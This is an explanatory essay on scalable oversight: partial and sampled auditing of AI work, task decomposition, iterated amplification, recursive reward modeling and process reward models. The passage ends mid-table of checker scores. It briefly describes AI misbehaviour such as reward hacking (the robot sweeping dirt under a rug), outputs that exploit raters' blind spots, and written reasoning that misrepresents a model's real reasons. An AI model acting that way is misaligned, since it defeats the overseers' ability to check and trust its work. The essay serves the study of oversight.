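# Checking Part of an AI's Work: What Audited Judgments Show About the Whole

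## What it means to check part of an AI's work

A long answer from an AI system rests on many smaller judgments, such as whether a study counts as evidence, whether one line of a calculation follows from the previous one, or whether a function returns the right value. A person deciding whether to rely on the answer can usually check some of these judgments but seldom all. Partial checking means examining a portion of the work and inferring something about the whole. The practice is much older than AI. Factory inspectors accept or reject a shipment after opening a few boxes, and Dodge and Romig published tables for doing this in 1944. Partial checking matters more with AI because AI systems can produce large amounts of work at little cost, while the time people have to read it grows slowly.

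AI safety researchers treat partial checking as one piece of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too large or too hard to judge directly. An early source for the term is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which used the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Users can't do that for every training example, so designers use measures that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can score well on these by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper proposed an experiment in which the system sees its true reward on only a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it can learn nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward on all of them.

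*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasizes systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes both that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all. These two difficulties call for different remedies. A reviewer who could judge any single item but has no time for all of them can check a sample, but looking at more items doesn't help a reviewer who cannot judge even one.

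### Why reviewers run out of time

Software companies log their code reviews, so the shortage of review time can be measured. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague ordinarily reads before they are merged. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

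Over the same period, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly. This doesn't show that the missing human review had little value, and He et al. don't claim that it does. The measure includes only failures that someone notices and bothers to reverse, so it misses defects that emerge slowly and code that has become hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company that was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for the tools.

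Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues more generally that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. That seems right for code, but it is less obvious in fields where experts already disagree about what good work looks like.

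The natural response is to have another AI review the work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes delegating oversight to cheaper AI judges, on the expectation that human oversight of every action would be too expensive. It describes these judges as less accurate than the expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. A person then has to check the judge, and can check only part of its work. AI review also doesn't clearly reduce the burden on the people who adopt it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume.

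### A constructed example and the basic terms

Suppose an AI reviews 99 papers on a drug. For each paper, it records yes if the paper is sound and supports the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, and no otherwise. It concludes that the drug lowers blood pressure because most of the entries are yes. A human reviewer has time to check 10 of the papers. This is cruder than a proper medical review, which would give a large, careful trial more weight than a small, sloppy one.

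Each of the 99 entries is a *judgment*, meaning any intermediate answer, reasoning step or claim that someone can mark right or wrong on its own. This is harder when an entry has more than one interpretation. For example, if a paper reports a fall in the upper blood-pressure figure but not the lower, the entry "lowers blood pressure" is right under one interpretation and wrong under another. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, splits such an entry into separate claims when one interpretation could be true while the other is false.

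The *conclusion* is the final answer or recommendation that the judgments are meant to support, here that the drug lowers blood pressure. A *combining rule* turns the judgments into the conclusion. The AI here uses a majority rule, so 50 yes entries out of 99 are enough. A mathematical proof has a stricter rule, under which every step must hold.

An *audit* checks a chosen subset of the judgments against a trusted standard, such as the reviewer's own careful reading of ten papers. The *checker* is the person, model or program that marks a judgment right or wrong.

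*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on the intermediate steps. Outcome supervision needs someone who already knows the right answer, and nobody does when a review is commissioned to find out whether a drug works. It also accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied grade-school problems, where the final answer is easy to check, and found that 14% of the correct final answers from the best earlier method came with at least one wrong step.

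### Decomposition, process supervision and sampled auditing

In *decomposition*, someone splits a question too big to answer or check at once into smaller ones, people or models answer or check these separately, and a further step combines the results. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes how OpenAI applied this to book summaries. A model summarises each page, then summarises the joined summaries, and continues until it has covered the book, so that a person judging the result can consult chapter summaries instead of the full text. The notes also mention that the final summary may miss the high-level plot, which no single page contains. In the drug example, the reviewer could split the entry for one paper into smaller questions, such as whether the trial assigned patients at random and whether the reported fall is bigger than chance would produce, and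 check those. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) counts two well-known proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, as versions of decomposition.

Process supervision labels each step of a worked solution. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Earlier steps were labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". The researchers obtained 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions and used them to train a model that scores steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that such labels can pinpoint where a solution went wrong, which a single verdict on the whole cannot do. However, each step must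 have its own right answer, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks labels of this kind. For the drug reviewer, process supervision would mean checking the AI's reasoning about one paper line by line.

In *sampled auditing*, the auditor draws a few judgments at random from the entire list, the checker marks them, and the results are used to estimate how many errors remain among the unchecked judgments. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a simple version in which the auditor draws claims at random from a document and passes the document if every drawn claim holds up. With the drug papers, the reviewer would pick ten of the 99 at random. The resulting estimate would cover the other 89 as a group but would not identify which ones are wrong.

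### From ten papers to the conclusion

Suppose the reviewer draws ten papers, reads them, and agrees with the AI on all ten. Trusting the conclusion on that basis requires four inferences, any one of which can fail even if the other three hold.

The checker has to be right about what it checks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes the simple mistakes people make when they lack time, attention or care from their misjudgments of hard cases, which occur even with full information and plenty of time. Extra time helps with the simple mistakes but may do little for the hard cases. Any checker, human or not, can be summarised by its *detection rate*, the share of wrong judgments that it flags, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of right ones that it flags. Some theoretical work treats the human's verdict as correct by definition.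 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports an error by a human annotator who was checking the labels that AI judges had given to the behaviour of AI agents. The researchers traced one disagreement to the annotator, who had overlooked that the written criteria counted any editing of files, however trivial.

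The checked judgments also have to resemble the unchecked ones. A reviewer has grounds to assume this if she draws her sample at random, but not if she picks the ten shortest papers or the ten she already knows. Reviewers rarely draw at random. In answer to a question from Newman and colleagues, 71% of 322 developers said that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it leaves them knowing little about the low-level code they skip. Selection can also make a figure look more general than it is. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), human reviewers kept 14 of 20 labels that an automated checker had assigned. That 70% does not estimate agreement across all the records, because the 20 were not drawn at random and the humans could look up evidence that the checker did not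 have.

Even a proper random sample of ten is small. If the entries for all ten papers are correct, quite a few of the other 89 could still be wrong. The overeagerness study used ten cases per judge, drawn from flagged, unflagged and borderline ones and weighted to represent the full set, and claimed only that this would expose a badly miscalibrated judge.

Next, the judgments together have to be enough to settle the conclusion. A few mistakes don't change the result when 90 of the 99 entries are yes, but a single wrong yes reverses it when the count is 50 to 49, so the reviewer can't tell from an error rate alone whether the conclusion stands. Bańka and Chudziak count a document as reliable only if none of its claims is false, which suits a proof but is stricter than a majority vote requires. They don't address claims of unequal importance or errors that occur together. An AI that misreads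 the same statistical test in paper after paper would make errors of the second kind, perhaps all pushing the count in one direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example of unequal importance. If a human judge misjudges how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own), the mistake could invalidate any larger assessment that cites the experiment. The rule for combining the judgments can also be wrong. Even if all 99 entries are correct, the drug could still be useless if the trials that found no effect were never published.

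Finally, the written judgments have to be the ones that led the AI to its conclusion. *AGISF Week 4* warns that the reasoning a model writes out can misrepresent the true reason for its answer. The AI might have based its verdict on the drug on something in its training data and generated the 99 entries to fit. For this one table, the reviewer can partly get around the problem because she can recount the entries herself, and a sound table supports the conclusion however the AI reached it. The problem matters more if she wants to use the same AI for the next drug, because she would be assuming that it actually follows the method it wrote down.

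She has 99 entries but time to check only ten papers. If all ten entries are correct, how confident can she be in the other 89, and in the conclusion that the drug lowers blood pressure? If one of the ten is wrong, should she reject that conclusion? Would she learn more by spending the same hours on the sub-questions behind a few entries, or on the AI's reasoning about a single paper?

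## Splitting a task into judgments that can be checked separately

The reviewer of the blood-pressure drug can split even one of the 99 entries into smaller questions. Besides asking about random assignment and chance, she might ask what the comparison group received and how many people kept taking the pills. A colleague who has never heard of the drug can find out what the comparison group received in a few minutes if he has the right page of the paper.

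### How a question becomes a tree

In decomposition, whoever has a question that is too large to answer directly splits it into sub-questions and later combines the answers. Each sub-question goes to a person or model that sees only that sub-question and the material that comes with it. Whoever receives a sub-question that is still too large splits it the same way, until a person can check every remaining piece.

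This produces a tree, with the original question at the top and the smallest questions, the leaves, at the bottom. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, give the example of a research report on climate policy. One sub-question is which measures are most promising, and a smaller one beneath it is how effective reducing food waste would be. They call it an open question how far natural tasks can be split this way.

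Checking a tree includes checking the choice of sub-questions and the conclusion drawn from the sub-answers, as well as the sub-answers themselves. Suppose colleagues correctly report that a trial assigned patients at random, used a placebo and saw blood pressure fall by 8 points. The entry "sound" could still be wrong if half the patients dropped out and nobody asked about that, or if blood pressure fell just as much in the placebo group and the person who combined the answers didn't compare the groups. An audit that samples only the sub-answers would find neither mistake.

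### Which parts of the tree a person sees

Ought, a non-profit research group, studied a version with a person at every node of the tree. Andreas Stuhlmüller describes it in Ought's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018). Each person gets a workspace with one question and a short time limit, such as 15 minutes. They can reply, make notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, and a budget limits the size of the tree. A question can include a pointer to something too long to paste in, such as a book.

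The time limit and the isolation keep anyone from building up a private understanding of the problem, so whatever the answer depends on has to appear in some workspace. An auditor could open any workspace and see everything its occupant had to go on, whereas each occupant sees only their own.

Stuhlmüller later clarified that *factored cognition* names a research question, not by itself a way to make AI safe. The question is whether people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. The workspaces can in principle carry out any algorithm, but Ought wanted to know whether people could come up with the right one when nobody has more than a few minutes. Stuhlmüller expected difficulty with a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, because someone who has worked through the first half uses concepts that took a long time to form. He also mentioned judging whether a politician's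 statement is true, where people seem to adjust hunches they find hard to put into words.

*Iterated amplification* replaces most of the people with copies of a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert receives a question, writes a sub-question, gets an answer from a copy of the model, and after a fixed number of such exchanges gives her own answer. The model then learns to produce that final answer directly from the question. At first its copies return nonsense, and the expert can answer only what she could have answered alone. Once the model has learned to answer those easy questions, she can delegate them and answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. The expert with her assistants remains slightly more capable than the model alone, and the model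 keeps improving by learning from her answers.

To save the expert's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. This second model produces the examples that the main model learns from. When the expert takes part, she sees one question, her own sub-questions and the model's answers to them, but not how the model reached those answers. After training, the main model answers directly, without building a tree of sub-questions, and may take a quite different route from hers.

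A commenter on Ought's talk objected to this last step, asking why anyone would split a question that a person could have answered whole if training keeps only the top question and its answer. The commenter saw the point of splitting only when the task is too hard for one person. That seems right to me about training data. Keeping only the top question and its answer also affects auditing, because the small steps a person could have checked are no longer there when the model is in use.

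*Recursive reward modeling* splits up the evaluation of a piece of work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In ordinary reward modeling, a model learns from a user's feedback to score what an AI agent does, so the agent can train without asking the user each time. This fails when the user can't judge the agent's work. Leike and colleagues therefore propose first training simpler agents to help the user judge the next one. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helpers would summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. The user would then rate the novel using their reports.

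The user trains the helpers in the same way, on tasks that are easier to judge. She gives feedback at every level, but above the first she depends on reports from lower levels, and her share of the work shrinks as the hierarchy grows. The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation. In the drug review, for example, a bare "yes" is hardly easier to evaluate than to produce, but a table of 99 entries at least gives the reviewer something to look up.

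### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, the model is given a shuffle of 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after, for example, 16 rounds of the same shuffle. This question can be split into two smaller ones, where the item is after eight rounds and where an item starting from that position is after eight more. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and evaluating a long chain of variable assignments. The model learned all five almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas the source of the splits handled only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task.

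The splits came from a hand-written program standing in for the human expert, so every split was known to be good. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach with human labelers on a real task, the book summarization described earlier. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The resulting tree usually had three levels of summaries above the summaries of the passages themselves. Labelers wrote or compared summaries for single nodes drawn from the tree. They judged each summary only against the text that the model had received at that node, with some earlier summaries for context. At the higher nodes, that text consisted of other summaries, so a labeler could approve a summary that faithfully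 repeated an error in them. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting comparable data by having people read whole books would cost over 50 times as much per data point.

For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. The full-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual nodes, so the node scores gave too favourable a picture of the whole. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate as summaries are themselves summarized. Some of it may also be due to raters using a different standard for the final summaries, since they had read the book.

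By then Ought had moved from experiments on breaking down tasks to experiments on breaking down their evaluation, as *What we do and why* (2019) describes. In one experiment, each participant saw a single step of an argument about a movie review, without the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) found that this could separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, while a baseline without decomposition did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of one to five steps, so Ought considered the method brittle. Owain Evans shared the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), where Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

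*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), also from Ought, is probably the most useful of these experiments for an auditor because it shows which steps failed. The task, answering questions about the full text of medical trials, was close to the drug reviewer's. In the starting system, a ranking model selected the paragraph most relevant to the question, and a language model answered from that paragraph. Developers ran the system on papers for which they already had correct answers, read the record of every step to find the one that had failed, split or rewrote that step, and ran the system again.

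| Task | Answers tested | Starting system | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups of patients did each compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did patients stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

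These gains should be discounted somewhat. For the placebo description, the rise from 25% to 65% is eight more correct answers out of 20. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% on the first task, so the elaborate version added little there, but the search got only 10% on the second. For the questions about experiments, groups and adherence, Reppert and colleagues tried six revised versions on the same test set and highlighted the best, which tends to inflate the result. That version also did best on the language-processing papers, a field they hadn't developed it for, which is somewhat reassuring.

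I find the failures more informative than the gains. When asked how well patients stuck to the treatment, the starting system wrongly answered 51 times that the paper didn't mention it, which accounted for 80% of its errors on that question. In all 51 cases, the selected paragraph didn't contain the information, so the answer was correct for the text the answering step received. A checker who compared each answer with its paragraph would have passed all 51, and would have had to look at the rest of the paper to see the problem. The answering step also had faults of its own, since accuracy rose only to 77% even when the developers supplied the right passages by hand.

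### Splitting a long text into claims

An auditor can also split a finished text, whether or not the AI worked by sub-questions. In *claim splitting*, a person or model breaks the text into short factual claims, and a checker compares each with a source. FActScore, a measure from 2023, is the share of such claims that a reference source supports.

The share of claims that are correct depends on how finely the text is split. Take the sentence "In a trial with 120 patients, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points, more than the placebo did", and suppose only the comparison with the placebo is false. If the auditor treats the sentence as one claim, the score is zero out of one. If she splits it into the number of patients, the fall in blood pressure and the comparison, the score is two out of three. Counting "there was a trial" as another claim raises the score to three out of four, though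 the text hasn't changed and the claim that matters most to the conclusion is still false. Scores for two texts are comparable only if both were split using the same method.

Short claims are easier to check, but they can lose context. A checker who sees only "The drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points" doesn't know which trial to look up. One remedy is to write the missing context back into each piece. Reppert and colleagues tried this on the paragraphs that their system selected. With the added context, accuracy rose from 55% to 65% on identifying the experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% on the patient groups and from 61% to 54% on adherence. They found that most passages about adherence were already clear and that the additions brought in noise. The first two tests had only 50 answers each, so none of this is firm, but adding context evidently doesn't always improve accuracy.

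Finer splitting also gives the checker more opportunities to raise a false alarm. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another. A text that contains no errors then gets at least one flag with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where *n* is the number of claims. That is about 19% for 4 claims and 87% for 40. On the other side, a checker is less likely to overlook a false number in a six-word claim than in a long paragraph, so the detection rate may rise. Whether finer splitting helps depends on which effect is larger for the checker in question, and an auditor can measure that by running the checker on a few texts with known errors at two levels of detail.

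### Mistakes that no single piece contains

Wu and colleagues give an example of lost context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeler with only the same passage might well accept that summary. At the next level up, the labeler sees only the summary, where a marriage proposal looks like an important event that the next summary should keep.

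Giving each node more of the surrounding text would fix that case. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers consult the original book, but the models of the time could not process enough text, and the change would have complicated the work. Themes spread across many pages are harder to preserve. A growing resentment between two characters, for instance, may be lost because it shows only in small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

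Contradictions can disappear in the same way. Two of the 99 drug papers might report the same trial, one with 120 patients and the other with 140. Each sub-answer matches its own paper, but nobody sees both. The remedy is to add a step that compares answers. The hand-written program of Christiano and colleagues had a similar step. When it received a next stop on a route that wasn't connected to the starting point, it returned a question mark instead of a distance. It could do this because it could look up whether two points were connected, but few questions about drug trials can be tested so cleanly.

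Pieces that work well separately can still be combined badly. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. It has one routine that asks a person for their preferences, another that finds a restaurant everyone likes, and a third that books a table. All three work properly. If the agent runs them in the right order, it makes one booking. If it books every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one everyone likes, it makes unwanted reservations. Mai and colleagues propose keeping the pieces about as hard as a person can manage, because very simple pieces shift more of the difficulty to the step that combines them. They report no experiments.

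Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues that measured how often a language model fails to combine correct sub-answers into a correct overall answer. When the model had answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the overall question wrong around 40% of the time. The gap narrowed when the model wrote out its reasoning, and also when it posed and answered follow-up questions. The study tested models from 2022, so it is weak evidence about the rate today, but it does show that the accuracy of sub-answers and the accuracy of the overall answer should be measured separately.

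### Checking the split itself

Leike and colleagues require the split to cover every aspect of the work. If the user forgets to evaluate one aspect, the new agent may do anything with it, because nothing in its training discourages that. In the fantasy-novel example, an agent whose helpers report on plot, spelling and characters could copy its plots from published books without lowering its evaluation.

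They suggest that one agent propose how to split the task and another look for what the split leaves out. This takes little work and is probably worth doing. But two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things, and an omission leaves no wrong sentence for a critic to find.

Ought's talk describes a way to make the split explicit. A person faced with a hard problem first asks, as a sub-question, what approach to take. The answer is a written plan, and the person then asks, as a second sub-question, for the result of carrying it out. The choice of sub-questions now has its own node, which someone can mark right or wrong like any other. An auditor who samples judgments at random from such a tree will only sometimes draw the plan. Because the plan matters far more than a typical leaf, it makes sense to check it every time and sample only the leaves.

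Another test is to split the task a second way and compare the results. Wu and colleagues noticed that moving the boundaries between passages significantly changed the model's book summaries, even with no randomness in its writing. Two different summaries of a novel can both be good, but if a second set of sub-questions changes the answer about a drug paper from yes to no, at least one of the two routes contains a mistake. The reviewer then knows to check that paper more closely.

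The surest way to test a split is to have a person do the whole task in a few cases. The labelers who read all 40 books did this, and so did the people who prepared correct answers for Reppert and colleagues. The drug reviewer could read two papers in full before looking at the AI's sub-questions, and write down what she would have asked. If her list includes how many patients dropped out and the AI's sub-questions don't, she has found a fault that may affect all 99 entries. This test works only when a person can do the whole task. No one can do that for the tasks that iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are meant for, so confidence in the split has to come from similar but easier tasks.

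### The case for building systems this way

So far the tree has mostly been a means of checking. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues for building AI systems that work this way themselves, and presents the argument as a reframing of existing ideas. Reppert and colleagues, who apply the term process supervision to systems built from separate steps, give the reasons in more detail. Nobody can wait decades to see whether a long-range forecast was right, so people have to judge it by its assumptions, evidence and reasoning. A system trained only to produce forecasts that people rate highly may learn to produce ones that look systematic but are worse in ways the raters can't measure, or even to exploit the raters' blind spots. A system has less opportunity to do this if it consists of steps that people understand and nobody trains the whole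 chain to please a rater. Users can also inspect and correct those steps.

The main objection to splitting a task is that training a model end to end, on results alone, gives better performance. Reppert and colleagues at Ought thought that composed systems were ahead in 2023 because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. But they expected that outcome-based training would eventually "crush" their approach unless the tools for building such systems improved. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that solving an interesting problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, which is why their method discards the tree.

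The objection has largely held up where answers are easy to verify. Mai and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that was rewarded in training according to a check on its final solution and learned to plan and correct itself without anyone specifying those steps. The gains in Ought's experiments came mostly from helping a model find the right passage in a long paper, and that help should be worth less now that models can read many papers at once. Neither point shows whether the objection holds for forecasts or drug reviews, where no verifier can confirm the answer and the choice is between rating the finished product and checking how it was produced.

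A commenter on Stuhlmüller and Byun's post raised a different objection, that people can supervise only so much and might do better to spend that effort specifying the desired outcome than designing and improving complicated chains of steps. For the drug reviewer, this would mean deciding how large a fall in blood pressure matters, over what period and for which patients, before she checks any sub-answer. She should do some of this anyway, because otherwise she can't tell whether the AI asked the right questions. But a precise definition of success helps her judge the AI's conclusion only if she can find out whether the drug meets it, and for that she still has to read trials.

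## Checking the steps of a solution

Suppose the drug reviewer picks one trial and reads the AI's reasoning about it, which has five steps:

1. The trial gave the drug to 60 patients and a placebo to 60 others.
2. Blood pressure fell by 8 points on the drug and by 5 on the placebo.
3. So the drug lowered it by 4 points more than the placebo did.
4. Chance would rarely produce a difference of 4 points between groups of this size.
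5. So the entry for this paper is yes.

Step 3 is wrong because the difference is 3 points. Steps 4 and 5 contain no new errors, but they use the wrong figure from step 3. The entry may still be right. Process supervision collects judgments of steps like these, usually to train a model to judge the steps of new solutions.

### From step labels to a score for the solution

Someone first has to split the solution into steps, often at the line breaks. An annotator then marks the first wrong step, as in the study by Uesato and colleagues, and need not judge the later ones. Researchers differ on how to label the steps after a mistake. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) instructs model checkers to mark any step built on an earlier error as wrong, so steps 3, 4 and 5 would all fail. The instructions in *OPV* (2025) are lenient about mistakes that the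 solution later corrects. If step 4 had begun "wait, 8 minus 5 is 3", step 3 would pass. Anyone comparing error rates from two studies needs to know which rule each used, because the choice can change the count from one wrong step to three, or from one to none.

A *process reward model* is trained on the labels to score each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, by how likely that step is to be right. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), the model reads the solution and makes a prediction at the last token of every step. To find the first error, a user can set a threshold and take the first step that scores below it.

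The step scores must then be combined into one score for the solution, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Suppose one solution has 40 steps that each score 0.97, and another has three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3. Both products are about 0.3. The minimum is 0.97 for the long solution and 0.3 for the short one, so it distinguishes a solution with one very doubtful step from one that is merely long. The product equals the probability that every step is right only if the scores are accurate and the errors are independent.

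Adding or averaging step scores can hide a step that makes the answer wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a mathematical study of inspection in factories and in AI reasoning, looked at 50 AI-written solutions to grade-school problems. In 16% of them, the average step score was at least 0.8 but the answer was wrong.

Developers can have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest solution score, or they can use the step scores as rewards while training the model that writes the solutions.

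### What the first experiments found

The 2022 study of grade-school problems by Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps. Training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers as training on steps, and it needed fewer labels. The best system cut the share of right answers with a wrong step from 14% to 3.4%, but this required either step labels or a reward model whose outputs resembled them.

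At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues ran a larger experiment on competition mathematics, published in 2023 as *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Annotators supplied about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A process reward model, trained on the step labels, picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the gain over training on final answers as about 8%, which matches the relative improvement, while the absolute gain is 5.8 percentage points.

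The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the models learned from the same solutions and a large process reward model replaced the annotators. Process supervision still did better. They also found that labeling was about 2.6 times as data-efficient when it concentrated on solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

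The two studies reached different conclusions about whether step labels produce more right answers. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels, any of which could explain the difference. The measurements from both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but most later work still uses the studies' procedure.

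### Labels from repeated completions

Human step labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2024) popularised a method that avoids them and needs only problems with known final answers. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times from that point, and counts how many completions reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step gets a label of 75%. A cruder variant marks the step as right if at least one completion succeeds. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* trains its reward model to predict the percentages, whereas human labels would be 0 or 1.

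The percentage estimates the chance that this model, continuing from this point, still reaches the right answer, so it can be a poor guide to whether the step itself is correct. In the drug example, nearly every completion after the faulty subtraction would end in "yes", because differences of 4 points and 3 points lead to the same entry. The wrong step would therefore score close to 100%. On hard problems, a good opening step can get a low score because the model seldom completes the rest correctly.

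Tests suggest that confusing the two makes checkers less accurate. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared checkers on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, where 100 is a perfect score. Of two checkers built on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues averaged 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels averaged 28.9. Their scores were close on grade-school problems, at 68.2 and 62.5, but were 44.3 and 7.7 on the hardest problems. The training sets also differed in other ways, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Still, one would expect the gap to widen with difficulty if models can finish easy problems from almost any point. A newer method based on completions reached 61.7 with a better base model, but that base model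 scored 63.8 without any such training when the researchers simply asked it to check the steps.

Other methods use the change in the chance of success across a step. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a model on final outcomes, so that its score for an unfinished solution estimates the probability of a right answer. It then marks the first error where this score drops by more than a set fraction from one step to the next. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one.

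Theory gives a reason to prefer the change. Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding each step by its *advantage*, the amount by which it raises or lowers the expected outcome, leads training to the best possible policy, while rewarding the expected outcome after the step can lead to a worse one. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 60% does damage, but it leaves a higher chance than a step that raises it from 20% to 50%. The proof is about training, though, and the best reward for training can still be a poor label for correctness. The faulty subtraction has an advantage of roughly zero, the same as a correct line that restates the problem. When Fan and colleagues retrained AutoPSV on a current base model, it averaged 28.6 with 3,200 solutions and 45.3 with 197,000.

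### How well checkers find the first wrong step

The benchmark in these comparisons is *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of worked mathematics solutions. For each one, people have marked the position of the first error or recorded that there is none. A checker has to name that position or say that the solution is correct. Its score combines two accuracies, the share *a* of flawed solutions in which it finds the exact first error and the share *b* of correct solutions that it clears:

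F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that passes every solution has *b* = 100% and *a* = 0, so its F1 is 0. A checker with *a* = 81% and *b* = 90% has an F1 of about 85. *a* is stricter than a detection rate because a checker that correctly calls a solution flawed but points to the wrong line gets no credit.

Fan and colleagues tested a range of checkers. The table gives F1 scores on the grade-school set (GSM8K) and the olympiad-level set (OmniMath), and the average over all four sets.

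| Checker | How it learned to check steps | Grade-school | Olympiad-level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompting only | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final outcomes only | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompting only | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompting only | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
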